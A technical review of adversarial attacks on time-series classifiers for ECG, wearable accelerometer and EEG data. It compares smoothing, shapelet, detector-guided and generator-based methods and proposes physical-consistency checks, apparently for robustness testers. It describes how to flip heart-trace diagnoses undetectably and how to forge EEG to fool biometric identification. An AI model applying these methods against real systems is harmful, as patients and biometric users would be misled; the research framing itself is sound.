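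Their clearest example of a preserved label uses movement data from people writing digits in the air. SGM changed the network's prediction for 82.9% of the samples, but the plotted digits looked the same.

### A smoothed attack on heart traces

Han and colleagues force the perturbation to be smooth instead of penalising roughness. The attacker controls a series θ, and the network receives

X′ = X + (1/5) Σᵢ θ ∗ K(sᵢ, σᵢ),

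where ∗ replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve K that covers s readings and has width σ. The five curves cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 readings, with widths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10.

The search has two stages:

1. Run ordinary PGD for 20 steps to get a starting value for θ.
2. Run PGD on θ for another 40 steps, computing the gradient through the averaging and clipping θ to between −10 and 10.

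An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within ±10. A zigzag of ±10 in θ shrinks to about ±0.4 in the altered trace, while a constant offset of 10 is unchanged.

The data came from a 2017 competition and included 8,528 recordings, each made with a single pair of electrodes and lasting between 9 and about 60 seconds. The attack targeted the competition's winning network, which sorted recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. It tried to make the network label atrial fibrillation as normal rhythm, because missing that condition can lead to a stroke, and to make it give recordings from the other classes any wrong label. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

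Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, compared altered traces with their originals. On average, they judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. They also tried to pick out the altered trace in each pair, and were right for 95% of 100 pairs from ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs from the smoothed attack.

Han and colleagues overstate the result when they call the smoothed traces indistinguishable from the originals. The heart specialist chose correctly 65% of the time, and someone guessing on 100 pairs would score that high less than once in 500 attempts. But the specialist had the original for comparison, which most reviewers in practice don't. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

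Smooth adversarial examples had others near them. Han and colleagues added random noise to their examples, smoothed the result, and still obtained misdiagnosed traces for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. Joining the left half of one such trace to the right half of another, at a point where the two crossed, also produced misdiagnosed traces.

An attacker could instead finish an ordinary attack and smooth the result afterwards, at the risk of erasing the changes that misled the network. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) compared this with smoothing during the search, using universal attacks on twelve-lead heart recordings. Attacks smoothed during the search succeeded on 82.5% of recordings, and those smoothed afterwards on 80.3%. When the same perturbations were tried on a residual network, the rates were 58.1% and 16.6%. On a third network, which combined convolutions with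 a transformer, smoothing afterwards did slightly better. The two attacks also used different search methods, so the timing of the smoothing may not explain all of the difference.

### Changes confined to a revealing stretch

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* presents SFAttack (Shapelet-based Frequency-domain Attack), which limits where a perturbation falls and which frequencies it contains.

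A shapelet is a short stretch of a series that helps to identify its class. To score a candidate, a program slides it along every series in the dataset and records the smallest distance it finds in each. A threshold on that distance splits the dataset in two. The score is the information gain, or how much less mixed the classes are in the two parts than in the whole. For heartbeats, a good shapelet might be the main spike. SFAttack uses the best shapelet of each class and makes most of its changes in that interval:

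1. Compute the gradient of the loss and split it into the part inside the shapelet interval and the part outside.
2. Scale both parts to the same l2 length, then multiply the outside part by 0.1.
3. Convert the result into waves of different frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, set the slowest quarter of them to zero, and convert back.
4. Rescale the perturbation to its earlier length, take a small step, and repeat ten times.

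The restriction to a local interval is loose. With the published settings, the shapelet appears to cover half the series. Filtering after the split also puts some of the change back outside the interval, because the slow waves it removes extend over the whole series.

The attack is also meant to target the class most similar to the original, but the printed formula selects the series with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one.

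The experiments covered heartbeats, hand gestures (UWave) and speech sounds (Phoneme), with three classifiers. SFAttack's nine success rates average 83.1%, compared with 81.0% for SGM. The table compares the two methods on InceptionTime.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | l2 distance | DTW distance | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | SGM | 82.1% | 15.77 | 209.43 | 5.17 |
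| Heartbeats | SFAttack | 82.6% | 13.25 | 167.42 | 2.41 |
| UWave | SGM | 75.6% | 22.97 | 158.26 | 5.53 |
| UWave | SFAttack | 75.4% | 13.61 | 125.92 | 2.86 |
| Phoneme | SGM | 84.9% | 5.84 | 25.43 | 1.44 |
| Phoneme | SFAttack | 89.5% | 4.74 | 19.43 | 0.62 |

SFAttack made smaller changes by all three distance measures. The last column is hard to interpret. SFAttack removes the slowest waves, so its score there should be near zero unless the paper measured a different range of frequencies. SGM's score of 5.17 on heartbeats also equals FGSM's, although SGM is meant to shift change out of the fast range. Every attack had a budget of 0.25, but SGM's formula does not include a budget, so the experiment may not show SGM at its best.

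The paper also reports tests on heartbeats with one part of SFAttack removed at a time. Removing the frequency filter raised the low-frequency score from 2.41 to 5.39 and barely changed the success rate. Replacing shapelets with randomly chosen intervals lowered the success rate only slightly, from 82.6% to 81.9%, but made the perturbation larger, raising the l2 distance from 13.25 to 15.28.

Changes to a shapelet are the most likely to alter a series' true label, because the shapelet is the part that best separates the classes. For example, an attacker who reshapes the main spike of a heartbeat may change the kind of heartbeat the trace shows. Someone testing a classifier might do better to allow changes everywhere except the shapelet.

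Shapelets are also less suited to wearable data than to the UCR archive, where many series start at a fixed point in an event. A window from a phone can start anywhere in a stride, so an interval fixed for the whole class will often miss the intended movement. The movement also recurs some ten or twenty times in a walking window. If an attack altered half of those strides and left the rest nearly unchanged, the two halves would no longer match.

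### Slow changes against fast ones

SGM suppresses fast changes and SFAttack removes slow ones, but both address the same square waves. Pialla and colleagues think the jumps reveal the attack. The SFAttack paper classes a square wave as a low-frequency signal and argues that people notice the shift in level but mistake rapid oscillation for noise.

Each description fits part of a square wave. The next table shows four perturbations of a ten-second, 200-reading window from one WISDM channel, each with a largest change of 0.1. The lowest quarter of the window's frequency range ends at 2.5 Hz, so SFAttack would keep only the share of each perturbation shown in the last column.

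| Perturbation | l2 norm | Total variation | Second-difference score | Power above 2.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Smooth wave, 1 Hz | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.00005 | under 1% |
| Square wave, 1 Hz | 1.41 | 3.8 | 0.008 | 17% |
| Zigzag at every reading | 1.41 | 39.8 | 0.16 | nearly 100% |

The SFAttack filter would remove 83% of the square wave's power and leave short bursts around the jumps. SGM's fused lasso penalty is less effective here, because the square wave has a slightly lower total variation than the smooth wave. Total variation adds up the sizes of the changes between consecutive samples, so one large jump counts the same as many small steps in the same direction that reach the same height. The penalty therefore discourages zigzags but allows long plateaus with sharp jumps between them. The second-difference score distinguishes the two waves, so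 adding it to the loss would be a better way to encourage smoothness.

The paper that introduced SFAttack also argues that sign-based steps always contain more low-frequency change than steps that follow the gradient itself. This is true within a stretch where the gradient keeps its sign, but not always across a whole series, because positive and negative steps can cancel. For example, if the gradient for two readings is (3, −1), a sign step moves them by equal and opposite amounts and leaves their average unchanged, while a step proportional to the gradient raises the average.

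Neither side has much evidence from people reading the plots. The SFAttack paper reports no test with people, and one of its three measures of visibility is low-frequency change, which the attack itself removes. Pialla and colleagues relied on their own reading of the plots. Jia and Liao report that lowering their upper frequency limit from 15 Hz to 5 Hz made the perturbation visually indistinguishable, but they give no reader data either. Their finding is the opposite of what the case for SFAttack predicts. Han and colleagues did test clinicians, and their result favours smoothing, at least for heart traces. It doesn't settle the dispute, because PGD's square waves contain both slow and fast changes, and the clinicians may have noticed either.

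### A filtering device and a slow body

Many devices smooth their readings with a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. Suppose a phone records 20 readings a second and its filter blocks everything above 2.5 Hz. If an attacker makes SFAttack's changes before the filter, for example by shaking the phone, the filter removes almost all of them. If she makes them afterwards, on the server, they reach the classifier in full, but a screening program can detect them by checking for power above 2.5 Hz, which the phone's genuine recordings would not contain. A tester would learn little from the resulting failures, because the device could never cause them. With a 5 Hz filter, SFAttack could still use the band between 2.5 and 5 Hz.

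SGM works much better on this device because its slow changes pass through the filter, and its plateaus lose only their sharp corners. Jia and Liao also argue for avoiding fast perturbations in heart traces, because these are easy to filter out and experts see them as non-biological jitter.

The comparison comes out differently if the device records everything but the body moves slowly. In the WISDM recordings, walking and climbing stairs produce at most about two peaks a second, and gravity's pull on each axis hardly changes. Slow changes therefore carry much of the information that defines the activity, and SGM's smoothness term barely restricts them. Adding the rhythm of climbing stairs to a standing trace adds about a seventh as much total variation as adding a zigzag of the same height. A steady drift from 9.8 to −9.8 m/s², as if the phone had turned over during the window, adds no more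 than a zigzag of 0.05 m/s². The l2 term still penalises such changes, so the outcome depends on the weights.

Jia and Liao kept their adversarial perturbation below 15 Hz, smoothed it over about 50 milliseconds, and capped it at 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts depending on the electrode. They did not choose a target label, yet 90.2% of the successful attacks made the network label the trace a heart attack. The perturbation had raised the ST segment, the stretch after a heartbeat's main spike, and doctors treat a raised ST segment as a sign of a heart attack. Jia and Liao say the forged trace could deceive cardiologists as well as software. If it does deceive cardiologists, the network's label matches a doctor's reading and is not a mistake.

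SFAttack can't forge such a slow pattern. On a WISDM window, its filter also blocks changes at the basic rhythms of walking and climbing stairs, though not of jogging, whose peaks come about four times a second. The remaining changes are less plausible because a slowly moving body would rarely make them. A tester could try to allow only frequencies that the body produces and that don't affect the label, but few such frequencies may exist for activities that differ mainly in rhythm.

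### Smoothness that follows the original

The image attack in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) keeps the perturbation smooth where the image is smooth and lets it vary sharply across edges and textured areas, instead of using one range of frequencies for the whole input. It links each pixel to its neighbours, weights the link heavily if the two pixels look alike, and penalises differences in the perturbation across heavily weighted links. A more elaborate version enforces this smoothing at every step. Zhang and colleagues report that this version succeeded as often as the unsmoothed attack, with less distortion.

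For an accelerometer, SGM's penalty could weight each term |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| heavily where the original trace is steady and lightly where it changes quickly. The same change in the perturbation would then be penalized more while someone stands still than when a jogger's foot strikes the ground. A constant offset would still incur no penalty, because its total variation is 0 under any weights, so a tester would also need to limit the perturbation's mean.

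## Staying close to the real data: class distances, detectors and generators

Penalizing jumps or limiting frequencies can keep an altered signal smooth, but these fixed rules contain no information about what walking or a normal heartbeat looks like. Some researchers therefore use recorded data to define realism. They measure how far an altered signal lies from recordings of its own class, train a detector to pick out altered signals, or train a generator to produce signals that resemble the recordings.

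### Distance to a class

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, argue that the smallest perturbation is not always the hardest to notice. The shortest route across a classifier's boundary may leave a signal at the edge of its class, where it looks odd, while a longer route may end among typical members. Their camouflage coefficient measures the difference. For an altered signal X′ whose true class is i and whose predicted label is j, it is

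C(X′) = ( ‖X′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ ) / ( ‖X′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ ).

Here mᵢ is the mean of all test series in class i, computed separately at each time step, and dᵢ is the average distance of those series from mᵢ. Dividing by dᵢ and dⱼ accounts for one class being more varied than the other. Suppose an altered heartbeat lies 3 units from the mean of the normal class, whose members lie 4 units away on average, and 6 units from the mean of the abnormal class, whose members lie 5 units away on average. The coefficient is (3/4)/(6/5), or 0.625. Lower values mean better camouflage. If the coefficient is above 1, the signal is closer to the wrong class relative to each class's spread, and Wang and colleagues regard the attack as a partial failure because the classifier's answer is no longer surprising.

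The coefficient addresses label preservation more directly than a norm limit does, because it compares the signal's distances from the two classes. But it is a ratio, so a signal far from both can still score below 1. If two classes are equally varied and a signal lies 3 units from its own mean and 6 from the other, the coefficient is 0.5. Adding a perturbation 100 units long, perpendicular to the directions of both means, raises it only to 0.999. TSFool is also designed to keep the perturbation small, which rules out such extreme cases.

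The class mean causes more trouble with wearable data. In many heartbeat datasets, every series starts at the same point in the beat, so the mean looks like a heartbeat. But a WISDM window can start anywhere in a stride, so at any time step some walking windows are at a peak and others are in a trough. Averaging them cancels out the strides and leaves a nearly flat line at the level of gravity. The mean of the jogging windows is much the same line.

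If the two means are the same, the distances to them cancel and the coefficient reduces to dⱼ/dᵢ. Suppose jogging windows lie twice as far from the flat line as walking windows. Every walking window that the classifier mislabels as jogging then scores 2, and every jogging window that it mislabels as walking scores 0.5, regardless of how the attack changed them. If the means differ slightly, an altered walking window gets the best possible score, 0, when it equals the walking mean, which looks like someone standing still. A researcher would have to align the windows before averaging them, or measure the distance to individual recordings.

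### A search that starts from an existing error

TSFool finds its adversarial examples by looking for genuine series that the classifier already gets wrong:

1. Build a simpler model from the classifier's outputs that imitates the classifier but groups series by their visible features.
2. Look for a series that the simpler model labels correctly and the classifier does not. Call it Xᵥ. It should lie well inside its true class.
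3. Find the nearest series of the same class that the classifier labels correctly. Call it X.
4. Move X toward Xᵥ as far as possible without changing its label, then add slight random noise to push it across the boundary.

The printed formula for the last step uses the length of the difference between Xᵥ and X, which is a single number and would shift every reading equally. The description only makes sense if the step uses the difference itself.

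The result lies almost on a straight line between two real recordings of the same class. For aligned heartbeats, this is better evidence that the label is unchanged than a small norm is. The evidence is weaker for walking, because averaging two recordings that are half a stride out of step gives a nearly flat signal. Choosing the nearest series helps, because windows that are in step are usually closer together.

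Wang and colleagues designed the TSFool attack for recurrent networks, where they argue gradients are hard to obtain. They report that it outperformed six white-box and three black-box attacks in success, speed and imperceptibility on 11 datasets from the UCR archive and its multi-channel counterpart, the UEA archive. They also ran two studies with human participants and tested TSFool's adversarial examples against four anomaly detection methods.

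Gradient attacks on recurrent networks can work better than this argument implies. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary iterative gradient attack to change an LSTM's label for 82% of series in a gesture dataset (GunPoint) and 87% in a food-testing dataset (Strawberry). The same attack changed the label for only 11% of series in PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use.

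TSFool also chooses which series to attack, whereas most attacks have to alter every test series. Its success rate covers only series that lie close to one the classifier already mislabels, so it is not comparable with a rate over a whole test set. The search needs such an error as a starting point, so it cannot run if the classifier labels every available recording correctly.

For a tester, Xᵥ may be the most useful result of the search. It is a real recording with a known label that the classifier gets wrong, so its realism is not in question. The altered series can then help the tester find out how far from Xᵥ the errors extend.

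### Training a detector

A detector can learn what genuine series look like and flag anything unusual. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Gomaa and colleagues, 2020) describes normal series with measures from information theory and chaos theory, and treats attacked series as outliers. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this detector identified FGSM and BIM examples on UCR datasets with up to 97% accuracy. FGSM and BIM leave conspicuous square waves and sawtooth patterns, so a smoother attack would be a harder test.

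Sokerin and colleagues train their detector on both genuine and altered series, and then use it to improve the attack. The detector is a network of the same type as the classifier. It returns D(X), the probability that someone has altered X. A detector that had seen only strong attacks might miss weak ones, so they make the task harder in stages:

1. Alter the training series with a strong version of the attack, and train the detector to tell them from the originals.
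2. If its accuracy is above 90%, reduce the attack's strength by a fifth, alter the originals again, and continue training on the new series.
3. Repeat until the accuracy is no longer above 90%.

For the iterative FGSM attack, the strength is the size of each step. It starts at 0.03 and falls to about 0.005 after eight reductions.

The finished detector stays fixed while the attacker searches for a series that maximises

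L(X′, y) − α log D(X′).

The first term is the classifier's loss, which grows as the correct label y becomes less probable. The second grows as the detector assigns a higher probability to the series being genuine. The weight α sets the balance between them, and Sokerin and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100. They also tried replacing the weighted sum with the harmonic mean of the two losses, which needs no weight.

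If the detector converts its raw score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the second term's pull on that score is proportional to 1 − D. The pull is 99 times as strong when D is 0.01 as when D is 0.99, so a signal that already looks highly suspicious is pulled back toward the genuine ones almost not at all. The term can still keep a signal from becoming suspicious in the first place, because the search begins at a genuine series, where D is usually low. A term based on log(1 − D) would pull hardest on the most suspicious signals.

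### Efficiency and concealability

Sokerin and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency, E, as 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on altered series. They measure its concealability, C, as 1 minus the detector's F1 score. C is 0 if the detector catches every altered series without a false alarm, and 1 if it catches none. The overall score is the harmonic mean of C and E, 2CE/(C + E), which is low whenever either C or E is low.

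They tested the attacks on six UCR datasets and four kinds of network: convolutional, recurrent, transformer and state-space (which carries a summary of the series forward in time). The table gives averages over the 24 combinations. The last column averages the 24 separate harmonic means, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Harmonic mean |
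|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM, unmodified | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| SGM, which penalises jumps in the perturbation | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| Iterative FGSM with harmonic mean of losses | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| Iterative FGSM with weighted sum of losses | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The weighted sum gives up some efficiency for a large gain in concealability. A concealability of 0.878 means the detector caught only about 7% of the altered series. The weighted sum scored higher overall than SGM in 18 of the 24 combinations, tied in one and lost in five. In three of those five, Sokerin and colleagues could not train an SGM detector to their required accuracy.

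Sokerin and colleagues use the same detector to guide the attack and to compute the concealability score, and they report no separate detector for scoring. The score of 0.878 therefore measures how well an attacker who knows a detector's internals can evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. It doesn't show that the altered series would get past a different detector or a human reader.

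The comparison with the other attacks is uneven for the same reason. Neither the unmodified attack nor SGM uses the detector's gradient. Each family of attacks also had its own detector, and SGM's was trained on a version of SGM without smoothing. Sokerin and colleagues reported the settings and iteration with the best overall score. For the weighted sum, they could choose from 24 combinations of step size and α, while the unmodified attack had no α to adjust.

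The detectors also sometimes missed the attack they had trained on. On the coffee dataset with a convolutional network, the unmodified attack had a perfect overall score of 1.0, which is possible only if the detector missed every altered series. On a dataset of freezer electricity use, it scored 0.996 with the same type of network.

One possible reason is that the scored attacks were stronger than those used in training. Training used ten steps of at most 0.03, so a reading could change by up to 0.3 in total. The scored attacks usually ran for at least 40 steps of up to 0.05 each, and the printed formula does not cap the total. A reading could therefore change by as much as 2 in 40 steps, far more than in training. However, the attack could stop before 40 steps once efficiency exceeded 0.9, so it may instead have succeeded early with changes too small to detect.

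A fairer test would let the defender train a new detector, with a different architecture, on examples from the finished attack, and then measure concealability with that detector. TSFool's search does not use a detector, so its tests against anomaly detection methods avoid this particular problem.

A new detector would still not check whether the altered series belongs to its original class. The combined loss favors series that look genuine and don't receive their original label, and a real series from the other class meets both conditions. All six datasets have only two classes. If the attack turned one kind of coffee spectrum into a convincing example of the other, the efficiency score would count the classifier's correct answer as an error, and the detector would have nothing to flag. An attack could therefore score perfectly on both measures without revealing any mistake by the classifier.

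Adding the detector worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's probabilities. SimBA picks a reading at random, raises or lowers it by a fixed amount, and keeps the change if the correct label becomes less probable. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that these scattered changes form no pattern a detector can learn, so the detector does little to guide the attack. Attacking some networks also took very many steps. The benefit in the table therefore applies only to attacks that can follow gradients.

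### Generating a perturbation in one pass

Attacks such as iterative FGSM repeat their search for every series. With an adversarial transformation network, the attacker instead trains a network to turn series into adversarial examples, then needs only a single pass through it for each new series. Baluja and Fischer proposed the idea for images in 2018. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi applied it to time series, and Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) extended it to several channels.

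A network that generates perturbations does not necessarily make them realistic. GENADA, for example, uses a generator G but controls the size of the perturbation with an ordinary l-infinity limit:

δ = ε · tanh( G(X) ).

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so no reading changes by more than ε. During training, the attacker adjusts G until a fixed two-class classifier favours the opposite label. When Baronov and colleagues use the trained generator, they replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading moves up or down by exactly ε, as in FGSM. An iterative version adds up several smaller steps of this kind.

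Baronov and colleagues set ε between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data and tested three datasets with three types of classifier. Averaged over the nine combinations, FGSM changed the label of 48% of series and iterative FGSM changed 80%. GENADA changed 71% in a single pass and 74% in its iterative version. GENADA's averages are somewhat inflated because they use the best of several generator architectures for each combination.

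GENADA did better than iterative FGSM in three of the nine combinations. The gap was widest for the LSTM on PowerCons, where iterative GENADA changed 67% of labels and iterative FGSM only 11%. Even single-step FGSM changed 36% there, so iterative FGSM missed many of the adversarial examples that existed. The other two cases were on Strawberry, where single-pass GENADA changed 95% of the transformer's labels, against 89% for iterative FGSM, and led by less than half a percentage point on the convolutional network.

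The generator's main advantage is speed, but it still needs a classifier to learn from. Baronov and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, but training the standard generator requires gradients from the classifier. In an alternative version, the generator learns to copy a stored collection of iterative FGSM perturbations and needs no further gradients. They argue that a perfect copy can't outperform the attack it imitates, but an imperfect copy can, as one generator architecture did against two classifiers on the Strawberry dataset.

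Their plots show mixed results for concealment. Some of GENADA's series look smoother than those from iterative FGSM, while others look more obviously altered. They suggest adding a detector to the training objective, as Sokerin and colleagues did for gradient attacks. Sokerin and Zaytsev worked on both papers.

### Searching among generated signals

A generator can also restrict the altered signal itself. An autoencoder, for instance, consists of an encoder E, which compresses a window into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder G, which turns the code back into a window. Instead of changing the readings, the attacker changes the code z = E(X). She looks for a small η such that

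F( G(z + η) ) ≠ F(X).

Every candidate is an output of the decoder, so the attack can only produce the kinds of signals the decoder has learned to make. The generator of a GAN (generative adversarial network) can be used in place of the decoder. It learns to turn random codes into signals that a detector can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from recordings in many small steps, and the partly noisy versions can serve as codes.

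The choice of generator affects how well an attack works. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* uses a diffusion model to alter recordings of body movement. Its attack performed significantly worse when the diffusion model was replaced with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents each recording by a distribution over codes. According to the paper, the autoencoder has a single code, while a diffusion model provides a hierarchy of features. The recordings contain positions of body joints, not readings from a worn sensor, so the result may differ for acceleration data.

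A tester should first pass unaltered windows through the encoder and decoder. If a code has 32 numbers and a window has 600, the decoder can't reproduce most possible windows exactly, and the lost detail may be enough to change the classifier's output. Compression causes these misclassifications, so they shouldn't be counted as attack successes.

She also needs to check the label, because a small change to a code can turn a convincing walking window into a convincing stair-climbing window.

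### Forged brain signals

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, study systems that identify people by their brain signals, recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). They argue that realistically synthesizing one person's EEG from scratch remains an open problem, so their attackers alter a real recording instead. The recording can come from anyone, as long as it has the same number and arrangement of electrodes as the system expects.

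The system checks how strongly the electrodes' signals vary together. For a recording X with one row per electrode and T time steps, it computes the covariance matrix

XXᵀ / (T − 1),

plus a tiny constant on the diagonal. It then takes the matrix logarithm, rescales the result to length 1, and compares it with a template for the claimed person. With 31 electrodes, the comparison uses 496 numbers, however long the recording is.

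Reordering the time steps in the same way for every electrode leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so a shuffled recording that no brain would produce gets the same score as the original. To pass this check, an attacker has to match the template's 496 numbers but doesn't have to produce a believable brain signal. TSA-STAT's features are also unchanged by reordering the time steps.

Tapal and Bagley compare three attackers. One picks from eight simple alterations, such as adding noise, blending in another recording or boosting one frequency band, and learns which of them work. Another uses a variational autoencoder with a 32-number code to generate perturbations. Both learn from whether the system accepts a forgery and how much they changed the signal. The third, which has more information, trains a substitute for the system on enrolment data, then trains a GAN against the substitute, with a penalty on large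 perturbations.

The vulnerability varied significantly with the identification method and with what people were doing during the recording. Even without an attack, the features separated people much better when they reacted to images or imagined moving their hands than when they rested. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, the error rate was between 7% and 15% for those tasks and between about 31% and 50% (chance level) for resting recordings.

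If a system already accepts most unaltered recordings from other people, altering them can make an attack less likely to succeed. Tapal and Bagley point out that a real attacker would submit the recording unaltered. It would be plausible and physically consistent, and the system would still attribute it to the wrong person.

### People and devices missing from the data

Class distances, detectors and generators all depend on the available recordings being representative of the signals that can occur in use. WISDM's 29 volunteers all carried their phones in a front trouser pocket. A detector trained only on their recordings may flag the walk of someone who limps or someone who carries the phone upside down. A generator trained on the same data may never produce either walk. Both walks would also be far from the class mean for walking.

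A tester who relies on such a detector may exclude the cases she most needs. The classifier usually learned from the same people as the detector, so it is likely to make mistakes on the unfamiliar signals that the detector rejects. The remaining examples would then make the classifier seem more reliable for new users than it is.

The model can also wrongly accept unrealistic signals. Sokerin and colleagues' detectors learned to recognise particular attacks, so an unrealistic series can pass because it lacks the marks of those attacks. A generator fills the gaps between its training recordings with signals that may never occur in reality. It learns how channels move together only from examples, so its output may break the rules that relate the readings of sensors fixed to the same rigid device.

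Average error rates can hide both problems. Tapal and Bagley usually set their threshold to reject at most about 10% of the genuine recordings used for calibration. If each WISDM volunteer supplied an equal share of the data, one person would account for about 3% of it, so a check could reject every window from that person and still accept about 97% of the genuine data.

How researchers split their data also matters. Tapal and Bagley use half of the recordings from a session to enrol a person and the other half for testing, so the test can't show whether the system would recognise the same person the next day with the electrodes reattached. They also run an experiment in which the forger's starting material comes from a different dataset than the enrolled people. They first match the material's electrodes, length, frequency band and amplitude to the target system. This experiment shows how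 widely a forger can search for material, but not how the system treats a legitimate user on another device.

Small datasets make the problem harder to see. GENADA and Sokerin et al. both use GunPoint, which has only 50 training series. A detector trained on them is unlikely to learn how much genuine gestures vary.

A researcher can measure part of this error without creating any adversarial examples. She can train the detector on some of the volunteers and run it on unaltered recordings from the others, ideally made with another device. The share it flags estimates how many genuine signals it would wrongly exclude. For a generator, she can find the latent code that best reproduces each new person's recording and measure what is missing from the reconstruction. She should report the results for each person separately, because a low average could hide someone whose movements the model always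 rejects.

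## Physical consistency across sensors and time

Rather than leave a generator to learn from recordings how sensors behave, researchers can write the physical rules down. For worn sensors, the main ones are:

- A sensor has a limited range and resolution. For example, an accelerometer that covers ±16 g with 4,096 levels reports in steps of about 0.08 m/s².
- An accelerometer at rest measures gravity and nothing else.
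- A gyroscope, which measures how fast a device turns about each axis, must agree with the accelerometer about the device's changing orientation.
- Sensors on different parts of one body record the same activity. If the ankle is jogging, the chest can't be sitting still.
- Bodies have limits. Bones keep their length, joints bend only so far, and a heart trace with main spikes a tenth of a second apart would mean 600 beats a minute.

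Clipping each altered reading to the sensor's range and rounding it to the nearest level easily enforces range and resolution. Rounding can severely restrict an attack. With an l-infinity limit of 0.1 m/s², for example, each reading from the accelerometer above can only stay the same or move one step up or down. The other rules link several readings, so they are harder to enforce.

### A resting device that reads 10.8

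In the earlier example of the resting phone, an attacker adds 1 m/s² to the vertical axis throughout the window. With the vertical axis last, each reading changes from (0, 0, 9.8) to (0, 0, 10.8). An accelerometer's reading combines the effects of gravity and upward acceleration, so 10.8 means the phone is accelerating upward at 1 m/s². By the end of a ten-second window, it would be rising at 10 m/s and would have climbed 50 metres.

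A penalty for breaking the gravity rule is

(1/T) Σₜ ( ‖a′ₜ‖ − 9.8 )²,

where a′ₜ contains the three altered readings at time step t. The penalty is 1 for this window and 0 for the original. An attacker can add it to her loss, as TSA-STAT does with its statistical features. She can also use a projection, which multiplies each a′ₜ by 9.8/‖a′ₜ‖ after every step of the search. Here the projection restores the original window.

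If she instead adds 1 to the forward axis, the projection turns (1, 0, 9.8) into about (0.995, 0, 9.75), which is what a phone tilted by 5.8 degrees would record. The rule fixes the length of the reading but not its direction. A phone at rest keeps the same orientation, so all 200 readings must point in the same direction. Apart from noise, two angles then determine all 600 numbers in the window.

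Real accelerometers have noise and a constant offset, so the penalty should ignore small deviations. However, the offset should stay the same from one window to the next because it belongs to the device. The program should also use the original recording to decide when the phone is at rest. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the penalty by adding enough jitter to look like movement.

During movement, a weaker rule applies: the average acceleration beyond gravity over ten seconds equals the change in velocity divided by ten. Someone who turns round while walking at 1.4 m/s changes velocity by 2.8 m/s, so the average accelerometer reading should stay within roughly 0.3 m/s² of gravity. Checking this requires the phone's orientation at every time step, because the readings must be converted to fixed directions in the room before averaging.

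Common methods of creating extra training data also break the gravity rule. *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (Oishi, Birch and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiplying a recording by a constant to imitate a more vigorous movement also multiplies gravity. A factor of 1.1 turns 9.8 m/s² into 10.78 m/s².

### Rotation without a change in gravity

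Suppose the accelerometer still reads (0, 0, 9.8), but the attacker changes the gyroscope data to show a turn of 9 degrees per second about the forward axis. After ten seconds, the phone should have tipped by 90 degrees, so the axis that was vertical should read 0 and the sideways axis should register gravity.

Let uₜ be the direction of gravity's pull on the accelerometer, scaled to length 1, and let ωₜ be the rotation rate in radians per second. For a phone that turns without other movement, successive readings Δt seconds apart should satisfy

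uₜ₊₁ ≈ uₜ − Δt · (ωₜ × uₜ).

The cross product ωₜ × uₜ is zero when the phone turns about the vertical and largest when it turns about a horizontal axis. In this example, at 20 readings per second, the two sides differ by only about 0.008 at each step. A penalty that sums the squared differences over the window would be only 0.012, which ordinary noise could hide. A better check adds up the rotation over the whole window, predicts the final direction of gravity and compares it with the measured one. Here the two directions are perpendicular, so their squared distance is 2. The gyroscope's offset also accumulates, so the longer check needs a larger tolerance.

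The attacker can repair the inconsistency in either sensor. If she keeps the accelerometer readings, the nearest consistent rotation is

ω ← (ω · u) u,

which keeps only the part of the rotation about the vertical. A rotation of (9, 0, 4) degrees per second becomes (0, 0, 4). Gravity can't rule out the remaining 4 degrees per second, since someone on a swivel chair could cause them. A magnetometer, which works like a compass, could.

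If an attacker keeps the gyroscope readings, they have to rotate the accelerometer readings to match. The resulting data is physically consistent, but it shows a phone tipping over, and that motion may belong to another activity, such as lying down.

During a jog, the accelerometer measures gravity and movement together, so its reading no longer points in the direction of gravity, and these checks become harder to apply. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, note that combining an accelerometer with a gyroscope makes it possible to separate out gravity. The estimate is less certain during vigorous movement, so an attacker can change the signal more without failing the check. WISDM has no gyroscope channels, so it doesn't support this check.

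The link between the sensors also rules out some changes in timing. If someone makes the same movement twice as fast, the rotation rate doubles, the acceleration due to movement quadruples, and gravity stays the same. Playing a recording back at double speed changes none of these magnitudes. A 90-degree turn then takes half the time at the original rotation rate, so the gyroscope data give a turn of 45 degrees while the accelerometer data still show the direction of gravity changing by 90. Oishi and colleagues raise this objection to using time-warping to create training data, and it applies equally to adversarial examples within a DTW limit.

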